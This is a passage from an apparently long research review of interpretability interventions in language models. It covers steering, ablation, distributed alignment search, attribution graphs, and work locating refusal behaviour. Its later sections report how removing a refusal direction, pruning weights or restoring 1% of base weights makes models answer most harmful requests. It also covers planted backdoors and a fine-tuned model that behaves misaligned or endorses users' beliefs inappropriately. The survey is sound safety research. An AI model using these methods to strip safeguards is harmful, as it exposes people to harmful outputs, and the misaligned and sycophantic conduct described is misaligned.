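The same paper then kept the task but changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering effect didn't reverse with them. Steering was therefore partly pushing the models towards a particular word rather than the correct answer.

Steering and removal can also agree. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) found a direction that could produce a response mode it calls derailing, then removed that direction at all 80 layers. Derailed answers fell from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the data and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most answers but left the behaviour in place. The experimenters intervened at every layer because later layers can write a direction back after it is removed at one layer.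 This may partly explain why removal at a single token did so little in Llama. Removing the direction associated with refusals at one token also has a weak effect, while removing it everywhere suppresses refusal.

### Dormant pathways

Swapping seems safer than steering because the new amount comes from a real input and the activation moves no further than the natural difference between the two inputs. But the result also depends on how researchers choose the direction d. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns d by gradient descent on pairs of inputs, a base and a source. It trains d so that replacing the base's amount of d with the source's makes the model give the source's answer when run on the base.

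Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong in a network that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × the first unit + 2 × the second + 1 × the third. The output therefore comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant because its value is always zero, though it would affect the output if that value changed.

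The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one. If we run the network on the input 1 but replace the value along this direction with its value from the input 5, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the input 5. This happens because the first unit differs between the two inputs, and the swap adds half of that difference to the second unit.

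Ablating the direction doesn't expose the problem. Setting its amount to zero changes the hidden units to (0.5, −0.5, 1) and the output to 0, as if the direction had carried the signal. But setting both units to zero leaves the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. One search covered the 3,072 neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little. This MLP writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on anything later.

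They measured how much each swap reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. Swapping the learned direction reduced it by 46.7%. When they kept only the part of the direction that affects the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Swapping all the neurons at once gave −8%, meaning the model favoured the right name slightly more. They conclude that swapping the learned direction activates a dormant pathway, and call the result an interpretability illusion. But a direction they learned in the residual stream held up in further tests.

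Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject this label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply Makelov and colleagues' test to the third unit of the copying network, which does carry the signal. Part of this unit's direction lies in a combination of units whose effects cancel at the output. Removing that part changes the result of the swap from 5 to 1.8, so the genuine direction also looks like an illusion under this test.

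But the figure of 1.8 depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues define a swap using a vector of length 1, and at that length the remaining part gives the full 5. The remaining part of the illusory direction also gives 5 at that length, because the output depends on only one combination of the hidden units. In this network, the test flags both directions or neither, depending on the length, so we can conclude little from the example.

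Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. Swapping the MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of inputs, although the model solves the task 91.6% of the time, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also point out that the logit difference can change by a large percentage without changing the answer. For example, it halves if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to a signal, so three such shifts together would change the answer.

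In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may learn only to return the second answer. They would regard dormant pathways as "latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion" if better experiments confirmed them.

The effect is a poor guide to what the layer does in normal operation. Replacing all of the layer's activity didn't weaken the right answer, so the 46.7% shows only that intervening on the layer can change the output.

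### When a part does more than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses this comparison between a part and the whole to measure how much of a learned effect comes from the network. Published results often contain learned directions that change the output more than swapping the entire state does. One sentiment direction scored 109.8%, while swapping the whole state scores exactly 100%.

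Let Δ be the source's state minus the base's state, and let w be the gradient of the metric at the midpoint between them. The metric here is the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. To first order, swapping along d changes it by

(w · d)(d · Δ).

Summed over a full set of orthogonal directions, these effects equal w · Δ, the effect of swapping the whole state. The effect along one direction can therefore be larger than the effect of the whole swap only if the combined effect along the other directions has the opposite sign.

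Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this in two dimensions. The inputs differ only in the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0), while the output depends on both, with w = (1, 1). Swapping the whole state has an effect of 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and swapping along the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.207. The first of these effects exceeds 1 because the swap also moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, where the inputs don't differ. The other swap moves the state by −0.354 along that coordinate.

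If the output depends only on the second coordinate, with w = (0, 1), swapping the whole state has no effect, but swapping along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. This is another example of the dormant pathway. The input changes the first coordinate, which the output doesn't depend on, and swapping along the halfway direction transfers part of that change to the second coordinate.

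The potential excess depends on the angle θ between w and Δ. If all pairs of inputs share one such gradient direction, the best single direction has an effect

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

times that of the whole state. At the last state before the output, called the readout, the median angle was 79.7° on tasks with two possible answers, which gives a factor of about 3.3. Most of the natural difference between the inputs is therefore irrelevant to the choice between the two answers, which leaves a learned direction a lot of room to exceed the whole.

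Whether training pushes the effect past that of swapping the whole state depends on the objective. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable, so a larger effect still lowers the loss beyond that point.

In the paper's running example, Qwen2.5-0.5B has to complete a short film review with "great" or "terrible". Let T be the total effect of switching from one review to the other. Swapping the whole readout has an effect of exactly T, because the output depends on nothing else. DAS with cross-entropy had an effect of 3.0 T in this example, and between 2.0 and 4.8 T across six small models. In a wider test on 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters, its effect significantly exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task.

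Tanyel and Ayvaz then kept the same initial directions and changed only the objective, to a squared error that penalises any deviation from T. The resulting effect differed from T by a median of 3.0%. They also tested whether the whole state might score lower because it contains a second feature that opposes the target. They built sentence pairs that differ only in grammatical number, and DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases.

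A single site inside the network usually produces only part of T. At the verb in the film review, in layer 10, swapping the whole state had an effect of about 0.1 T, while the learned direction had an effect of 0.86 T. Across the six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Much of this excess came from changes in attention. Freezing the attention weights at their original values removed 58% of the total excess, while whole-state swaps kept 90% of their effect.

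At these sites, a squared error with target T still produces an excess, because T is more than the site contributes. Using the measured effect of the whole state at that site as the target removes most of the excess, but it requires a measurement that would already have revealed the problem.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone reporting a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of swapping the whole state at the same site, with a confidence interval. Do this for the site alone and together with one other region of the same layer, and use the setting in which the site contributes more.
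2. Report the learned effect divided by this reference. If the ratio is significantly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the learned effect is above zero but the reference isn't, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend freezing attention in every case, to find out how much of the effect depends on it. Here are four of their results for the film review, with effects as multiples of T:

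| Site | Learned effect | Whole state | Ratio | Share removed by freezing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | – | 88% |

The learned direction has about the same effect at "sweet" as the network itself produces there. It has a small effect at "I", even though swapping the whole state there has none.

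The check changes how to read some published comparisons. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by the size of their effects, DAS scores a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz find that this lead reflects an excess over the whole-state effect rather than a better choice of site. When they repeated the sentiment experiment, the direction that had scored 109.8% reached 114.7%, but the interval ran from 85.0% to 137.4%, so its effect doesn't reliably exceed that of swapping the whole state.

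But a high ratio doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. In Makelov and colleagues' experiment, the residual-stream direction that held up also exceeded the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%). A reference near zero doesn't prove that a site is irrelevant either, because the check swaps at most two regions and can miss information shared across three.

The experiments cover only swaps, in base models without instruction training, so the figures don't carry over to steering or ablation. Swapping just a direction computed as the difference between two average activations mostly had about the same effect as swapping the whole state. This is mildly reassuring, because many steering directions are computed this way. But the authors raise a concern, which they haven't tested, about edits trained to remove a behaviour. Because training rewards the edit for its effect on the output, the edit might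 suppress the behaviour through a route the network doesn't normally use, while leaving the usual route in place.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are a more ambitious attempt to predict what happens when features change. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a set of features that each read the residual stream at one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then replace the model's MLP neurons with these features. The resulting replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on about half of their test prompts.

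That is too inaccurate for studying a particular prompt, so they build a local version for each one:

- They add the transcoder's reconstruction errors back as constants.
- They freeze all attention patterns at their values in the original run.
- They freeze the divisors used in normalisation.

The local version reproduces the original run exactly. Each feature's input is now a sum in which every earlier feature contributes its activation times a fixed weight. These contributions are the edges of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local version to a Taylor approximation because it matches the model at one point but can diverge from it when something changes.

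To test a graph, they change features in the original model and look at the effects on later features and on the output. In most of their case studies, they multiplied the features by −1 instead of removing them, because setting features to zero often changed the output too little. Multiplying by −1 moves the activation twice as far as removal does. In a prompt where the model had to complete an acronym with "DAG", one feature that promotes the letter A had only a minor effect at −1 and needed a factor of −5 for a larger one, which moves the activation six times as far as removal does.

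They suspect that such large changes are necessary because the features capture only part of the model's mechanisms. If other parts of the model have some of the same effect, removing the features leaves that effect in place, whereas giving the features negative values can cancel it, as in the duplicated-feature example. The graph may still describe a real mechanism, but these experiments don't show that the behaviour depends on the listed features alone.

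Inhibiting features could have very specific effects. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally completes "36+59=" with 95. When the researchers inhibited the features for a final digit of 6, it answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9 in the last place. But inhibiting the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 and 6 would suggest.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the graphs with ablation. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. This is better evidence about removal than the case studies, but the test leaves out several sources of error. They compared only the sizes of the effects, not their signs, and they kept attention frozen during the ablations, so the test couldn't detect errors caused by freezing it. Direct effects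 between features are also nearly guaranteed to agree, since the graph and the experiment use the same fixed weights, so the comparison mainly tests whether the graph predicts what follows from those direct effects.

The researchers made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model, and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Errors compounded over further layers, and the predicted sizes of the responses became far less accurate than the predicted directions. A graph can therefore reliably identify the next step in a computation but give a wrong estimate of how much removing a feature would change the final answer.

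Freezing attention also hides some mechanisms. For example, given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" leads to the later one, but not why the model attended to it. The graphs also normally include only features active in the original run, so they omit any backup feature that becomes active only after a removal. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for such features by ablating others and recording which ones become active.

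### Selecting by attribution and testing by steering

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimated the effect of removing features and also tested features by steering. Their sparse autoencoder had about two million features, too many to ablate one by one, so they used attribution patching to estimate how much mean ablation of each feature would raise a completion's loss. Using the gradient alone would also have favoured features that could influence the completion but weren't active.

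Their first model had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, which also made it misbehave on unrelated questions. They collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, each pair responding to the same prompt, and selected the 100 features whose scores differed most between the aligned and misaligned answers. They then steered these features down in the misaligned model and up in a separate, well-behaved model, and had GPT-5 grade the answers.

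Compared with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models, more of these features changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. The same was true in a second case, a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. One feature, associated with provocative and extreme language, ranked first in both cases. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature tested.

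These results show that the selected features can control the behaviour, which is useful for finding candidates. But the experimenters didn't ablate the features, so the results don't show how accurate the estimated effects of removing them were. Ablating a shortlist would have been feasible. With 100 features and 70 completions, measuring the actual change in loss takes about 7,000 forward passes, if each pass ablates one feature at every token of the prompt.

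The shortlist can also leave out important features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge that attribution patching has false negatives where the model saturates, and steering only the top 100 features can't reveal the ones it missed.

Steering a feature down in the misaligned model is closer to removing it than steering it up in the well-behaved model, but it can push the feature below zero and cancel the effects of other features. Steering up shows that the provocative feature can cause misbehaviour in the well-behaved model. Because that model wasn't already misbehaving, the experiment can't show whether removing the feature would stop misbehaviour in a model that was.

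## Which claims about where safety behaviour sits survive actual removal?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Several research groups have reported that these refusals depend on a small part of the network, such as 3% of its weights or a single direction in its activations. That would help explain why safety training is easy to undo, and developers would know which parts to protect. But some of the groups chose these parts with gradients or masks, so support for their claims depends on how well they then tested removing those parts.

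### Four tests

A claim such as "refusal sits in these components" should pass four tests:

1. Removing the components in full ends the refusals.
2. The model keeps its other abilities.
3. Removing equally many random components doesn't have the same effect.
4. The result holds on prompts that played no part in choosing the components.

Some experiments that researchers call ablations don't meet the first condition. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified attention heads in reasoning models that work against refusal, and tested them by scaling down their output. Scaling down 3% of these heads was enough to bring harmful answers below 10%. This result is useful, but it applies to a point inside the cube, and removing the heads entirely could have a different effect.

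The second test is also needed to interpret the first, because a broken model can look like a successful removal. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) counts a harmful request as answered when the reply contains no typical refusal wording, so a model that produces only gibberish would be scored as complying with every request. *SafeSeek* has another model judge whether the reply is harmful, which would score the same gibberish as safe.

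For the third test, the random components should resemble the chosen ones in more than number. Many neurons are nearly silent on any given prompt, so removing a hundred at random may disturb the network much less than removing a hundred active ones. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared chosen heads with random heads matched for layer and magnitude. The random heads had the larger effect in 6 of 28 comparisons, but the chosen neurons had a larger effect than their matched controls every time. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also removed random heads for comparison, and the chosen heads had the larger effect in most cases. In these comparisons, however, both papers measured a signal inside the model rather than whether the model refused.

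A set of components that passes all four tests is a sufficient target, meaning that removing it is enough to end the behaviour, but removing a different set might also be enough. If refusal depends on an AND gate, for example, two research groups could remove different components and both correctly report that the removal ended refusal. Showing that a location is unique requires more evidence. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, argue that researchers should find the same safety region whichever set of harmful prompts they use, a property they call convergent identifiability.

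### SafeSeek's removals

*SafeSeek* uses a straight-through estimator to train hard masks that divide a model into a small part responsible for a safety behaviour and a large remainder. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it selected 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons. Completely removing them by setting their outputs to zero raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 0.8% to 96.9%.

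The effect carried over to AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, where the share rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. In Qwen3-8B the corresponding increases were from 0.3% to 99.2% and from 6.3% to 94.2%. Llama's other abilities declined somewhat, with accuracy falling by 2.9 percentage points on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and by 5.5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

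A second experiment looked for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The experimenters fine-tuned Llama to refuse any request containing a certain phrase, then searched for the neurons responsible. Removing 0.42% of the neurons lowered the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%, and to 0.4% on a different dataset, with almost no loss on GSM8K. Another backdoor, which made the model misclassify news articles rewritten as poetry, was harder to remove and still worked on 15.2% of familiar examples and 30.1% of examples from a new source.

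*SafeSeek* repeated both searches in Llama without the straight-through estimator, which leaves the masks soft during training:

| | Before removal | Hard masks in training | Soft masks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: heads removed | – | 3.03% | 0.20% |
| Safety: neurons removed | – | 0.79% | 2.72% |
| Safety: harmful requests answered | 0.8% | 96.9% | 21.1% |
| Safety: GSM8K | 70.5% | 67.6% | 41.9% |
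| Safety: MMLU | 69.7% | 64.2% | 57.2% |
| Backdoor: neurons removed | – | 0.42% | 0.10% |
| Backdoor: success rate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoor: GSM8K | 72.5% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Backdoor: MMLU | 68.8% | 67.2% | 25.9% |

The two versions reduce the backdoor's success rate equally well, but the soft version does so by breaking the model. It solved no GSM8K problems, and its MMLU score is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its replies to prompts with the trigger shared almost no wording with the reference answers.

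Damage to the model may also account for part of the gap in the safety test. After the soft version's removal, the model solved far fewer mathematics problems, so it may have been less able to carry out a harmful request, and the judge would count an incoherent attempt as safe.

### Why this doesn't isolate rounding

The masks in the table differ in size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of rounding a soft mask. In the safety test, the soft version removed a fifteenth as many heads but more than three times as many neurons. In the backdoor test, it removed only a quarter as many neurons but did far more damage, so the choice of neurons clearly mattered more than the number removed.

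The training itself also seems to have gone wrong. *SafeSeek* attributes the poor results to the search not converging on valid masks without the estimator. In Gerlach's terms, that would be a training gap, whereas rounding a good soft mask badly would be a discretization gap. *SafeSeek* doesn't report how the soft masks performed before rounding, which we would need to know to tell the two apart.

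The starting values suggest one way the training could have failed. The paper's appendix gives a starting value of about 0.55 for every mask, although the main text describes masks that start near 1. With hard masks in the forward pass, 0.55 counts as 1, so training begins with the intact model. If the soft version also started at 0.55, every masked output in every layer was initially cut nearly in half. The network may hardly work in that state, and training would first have had to repair it. A fair comparison would start both versions from the intact model and compare masks of equal size.

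### What SafeSeek's components are

*SafeSeek* doesn't report the effect of removing a random set of the same size. The soft-mask result partly makes up for this, since it shows that removing a few per cent of the network needn't end most refusals. But refusals might be more fragile than other abilities, in which case many removals of this size could weaken them. Only random removals would show how many do.

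Better evidence indicates that the location is not unique. When *SafeSeek* searched only for neurons, which by its definition include units inside the attention layers, removing 0.32% of them raised harmful compliance to 96.1%, and to 96.6% on AgentHarm. MMLU fell to the same 64.2% as before. The first search therefore didn't need to choose whole heads. A search restricted to heads reached only 60.2% compliance after removing 8.89% of them. At least two different kinds of removal are thus equally effective, so each is a sufficient target.

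*SafeSeek* also claims to have found a circuit that can refuse by itself. The circuit keeps 0.32% of Llama's heads and 1.38% of its neurons, and it answered none of the harmful requests. But a network that produced only gibberish after losing about 99% of its parts would get the same score. The paper infers refusal from the absence of harmful answers and doesn't report how the circuit responds to harmless requests.

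This circuit can't be the set whose removal ended the refusals, because that set has more heads and fewer neurons. *SafeSeek* trained the two masks together but for different purposes, and its backdoor experiment shows that they can differ greatly. The circuit that reproduces the refusal backdoor contains 1.7% of Llama's neurons and works by itself, with a success rate of 100% on prompts with the trigger and about 0% on others. The model with the backdoor removed shares 1.70% of Llama's neurons with this circuit, so it still contains almost the entire circuit.

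Judging by the figures, the neurons needed to stop the backdoor in the full model appear to be almost entirely different from those able to produce it alone. As with OR and AND gates, destroying a behaviour and reproducing it require different sets. *SafeSeek* takes the small size of this overlap as confirmation that the backdoor is separate from the model's normal abilities, but the overlap is small only because the circuit is small.

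### Restoring weights to their earlier values

Arora and colleagues applied Matryoshka attribution to the same model but looked for the weight changes that cause refusals. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started as a base model, which predicts text and has not been trained as an assistant. In this experiment, a component is usually a row of a weight matrix, and removing it means restoring its base-model value. This value has an advantage over zero because it comes from a working network in which the same row had a function.

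The method selected weights using a continuous relaxation, training soft masks that blend the two sets of weights. The reported effect comes from a hard mask that fully restored 1% of the weights. The table compares this result with other ways of changing the same model. The first two columns show harmful compliance, and the other three show performance on mathematics, instruction following and general knowledge.

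| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 2.6 | 27.1 | 81.0 | 74.7 | 69.1 |
| 1% restored, learned mask | 84.0 | 99.3 | 79.5 | 71.7 | 69.5 |
| 1% restored, gradient scores | 59.5 | 95.8 | 76.5 | 47.5 | 67.8 |
| Refusal direction removed | 68.6 | 96.4 | 81.5 | 76.2 | 68.6 |
| Base model with an assistant prompt | 52.7 | 86.2 | 4.0 | 27.5 | 67.6 |

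The learned mask passes the first two tests. It also passes the fourth, since training used neither SORRY-Bench nor the StrongREJECT prompts used for testing. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave similar results with 2% of its weights restored.

The gradient scores come from a version of integrated gradients that samples random points along the path. On SORRY-Bench, the weights chosen using these scores were almost as effective as the learned ones, but in instruction following they did worse, and the model lost more than a third of its score. Measuring only refusals would have suggested that the gradient scores were enough to identify the right weights.

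The comparison doesn't include restoring a random 1% of the weights, so it doesn't show how much a random restoration would do. The gradient row can't serve as that baseline, because its weights were also chosen for their effect on refusals. It shows only whether the learned mask is better than a method that takes less compute.

The full base model, in the last row of the table, gets a lower StrongREJECT score than the model with 1% of weights restored, because helpful answers score higher and the base model is a poor assistant. Restoring only the selected 1% works so well because it leaves the rest of the assistant training in place, while restoring more weights undoes that training too.

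One per cent of this model is still about 80 million weights, and they are not all in one place. In the larger model, the selected weights were more common in the second quarter of the layers. In the smaller one, Arora and colleagues found little pattern, except that slightly fewer of the selected weights were in early layers.

The number of changed weights is also a poor measure of how localised a behaviour is. Removing the single refusal direction altered 27.6% of the weights, because many matrices write to that direction, yet it ended most refusals with no clear loss of ability. The 1% restoration also ends refusals in the same model, so the weights that Arora and colleagues found are a sufficient target but not the only one.

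### Safety weights chosen by gradient

The claim that refusals depend on a small share of the weights comes from Wei and colleagues' 2024 study of Llama-2 chat models. They scored each weight by applying the first-order estimate commonly used in pruning to the loss on refusals, then set the selected weights to zero.

The highest-scoring weights failed the second test. Removing them ended the refusals, but average accuracy on six language tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Three of these tasks have two possible answers and the other three usually have four, so guessing would give about 0.375, and the model did no better than that. Wei and colleagues recognised refusals by their wording, so a model that could no longer write sentences would also have appeared to comply. They suggest that the damage to the model's language undermined its safety.

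Wei and colleagues got a much better result by excluding weights that also scored highly on ordinary instructions. Removing less than 3% of the weights then led the model to answer nearly all the harmful requests, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. They call this loss mild, but a fall from 0.58 to 0.5 would be about two fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. Removing low-rank parts of the weight matrices instead of single weights reduced accuracy less. In one case accuracy stayed at 0.58, while the model answered 71% of harmful requests under normal conditions and more than 90% under two kinds of attack.

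Wei and colleagues used gradient scores to choose candidate weights, but they decided which ones counted as safety weights by actually removing them. They tried many combinations of cutoffs and reported the best trade-offs between lost refusals and lost accuracy. However, safety weights that the gradient scores wrongly rated as unimportant never became candidates.

The 100 test prompts were new but came from the same collection as the 420 used for scoring. Random removal served as a baseline only in the reverse experiment, which deleted the weights with the lowest safety scores. Deleting 10% of the weights at random took accuracy below 0.5 and noticeably weakened safety, whereas deleting the lowest-scoring weights kept accuracy fairly stable and made the model slightly safer. This is good evidence that low scores identify weights that can be removed with little harm. It also shows that untargeted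 damage can weaken refusals, so the main experiment needed a random control too.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether protecting the highest-scoring weights preserves refusals. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless examples can weaken its safety, so they froze the safety weights and fine-tuned the rest. After 50 examples, the model answered 91% of harmful requests whether they froze none of the weights or 48%. Freezing two thirds lowered this only to 85%. The weights may have been necessary for refusal in the original model, but freezing them didn't preserve it. Other experiments have been more encouraging. *SafeSeek* kept about 94% of replies harmless by not updating its safety circuit during fine-tuning, compared with about 90% for ordinary fine-tuning.

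### Do different prompts lead to the same weights?

Li and colleagues tested four methods of locating safety regions, including Wei and colleagues' scores. They applied each method with ten sets of harmful prompts and measured overlap as the number of components in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one. For first-order scores, the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.46, depending on the model and the cutoff. Excluding weights important for ordinary instructions, the step that had made Wei and colleagues' removal precise, reduced the overlap to between 0.15 and 0.26.

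These overlap figures are less damning than they look. Ten random regions of 1% each would share practically nothing. The measure is also strict, because a component that appears in only one region enlarges the denominator. Suppose each region has 100 weights, with 80 common to all ten regions and 20 unique to it. The overlap is then 80 / 280 = 0.29, even though any two regions share 80% of their weights.

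Still, some of the disagreement is systematic. Nine of the ten prompt sets came from one source. For a method that selects neurons, adding the last of these nine lowered the overlap by only 3.3%, while adding the set from the other source last lowered it by 23.7%. When each set covered a single kind of harm, first-order scores also gave more similar regions for more similar prompt sets. The regions therefore depend partly on which harms the prompts cover.

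Another method attributes safety to a few consecutive layers in the middle of the network. Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce the experiment that was supposed to identify these layers, or get a unique set of layers from different prompts.

Li and colleagues compared the ten regions without removing them, so they don't show that all ten would be equally effective targets. They present their results as a diagnosis of consistency, and leave open whether the methods work in the settings where other researchers demonstrated them. Wei and colleagues did remove weights, which ended refusals and moderately reduced the model's ability, but there is no good evidence that these are the only weights responsible for refusals or that the same weights are responsible for every kind of harm.

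### One refusal direction or several

The best-known location claim comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), who conclude in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in the residual stream is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. When they removed this direction from the activations of 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, including a question about the health benefits of yoga.

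The experimenters tested this claim by removing the direction completely, at every layer and every token, rather than by using a gradient or a relaxed mask. They tested on prompts they hadn't used to find the direction. They scored both the wording of the replies and their harmfulness, which makes it less likely that a broken model is mistaken for a successful removal. An independent check, reported in Arora and colleagues' table, found the model's other abilities nearly unchanged.

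In some models, however, the result depends heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded after the removal:

| Model | Default system prompt | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
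| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With their default prompt, the Llama-2 models kept most of their protection even without the direction. That prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests led Arditi and colleagues to doubt that its content alone explains the difference. These models can therefore avoid harmful answers without relying on the direction, so it is necessary only under some conditions.

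Removing a direction throughout the network also differs from removing a set of heads or neurons, because it blocks a signal regardless of which components produced it. The experiment shows that refusals depend on something carried along this direction, but it does not identify which parts of the network recognise the harm and produce the signal.

Later work found more directions. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. A model can apparently still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed its refusal.

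Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal. Some were refusals of harmful requests, while others were refusals of incomplete questions or tasks the model can't perform. Pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles.

Steering hid these differences. The test prompts were chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B, adding any of the eleven directions raised both refusal rates above 90%. The directions mostly affected how the model refused, for example by citing the law or by pointing out that it isn't human.

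Removal separated them. Joad and colleagues took harmful prompts that each model normally refused and counted how many it stopped refusing:

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Best of the eleven | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| One direction from a mixture of all eleven kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The low figures in the first row are hard to reconcile with the paper's results for separate categories, where removing the safety direction made refusals of harmful requests collapse but left 30% to 50% of refusals in categories unrelated to safety. They also contrast with Arditi and colleagues' success rate of almost 80% in the same Qwen model. Part of the difference may come from how each group estimated its direction and chose its prompts. Joad and colleagues' random controls can't settle this because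 they apply to steering, not removal.

The last row partly supports the original finding, because the mixed direction is still a single direction and removing it ended most refusals in all three models. Removing one direction is therefore enough to end most refusals, even though refusal is not represented by a single direction. Joad and colleagues' explanation is that the eleven directions share a core of learned features, which a mixture would capture well, and that each adds features for a particular topic or style.

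Some refusal features may be backups. Joad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Prakash and colleagues that found refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. A gradient or a single removal in the intact model would miss these features, just as it misses the backup Name Movers in GPT-2 small.

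## Does locating a capability make it possible to remove it?

Developers want to protect a model's refusals but remove some of its other capabilities, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. "Removing" a capability can mean three things. Suppression means that the model no longer shows the capability on the test prompts. Deletion means that the parts that produce it are gone. Resistance to relearning means that further training doesn't quickly bring it back. This resistance matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can train them further.

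A component's high importance score does not guarantee that deleting it will erase the information, prevent the capability from returning, or spare other capabilities. Suppose a model can state a fact only if one component stores it and another, the reader, copies it to the output. Deleting either one stops the model from stating the fact, so both get the same score. If only the reader is deleted, the fact is still in the network, and a little training on other facts could create a new reader that restores access to this fact too. The reader probably also serves many other facts, so deleting it does more harm elsewhere than deleting the store. If the network has two copies of the store, deleting either copy alone has no effect, so each scores zero and a ranking by single removals puts the reader first.

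### Editing facts where they seem to be stored

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching used to locate stored facts. It adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores the original activations at one place in the network, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. Its results motivated ROME, a method that replaces a fact by changing one MLP weight matrix. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing predicts where such edits work, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model.

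The tracing effect did not predict how well ROME's edits succeeded. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Part of the reason may be that ROME almost always succeeded, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at all the other tested layers except the last.

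Replacing a fact also differs from removing it, since an edit can leave the original in place and write a stronger signal elsewhere. Hase and colleagues therefore tested four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact. Tracing results were related to editing success mainly for the kind designed to resemble tracing, and even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

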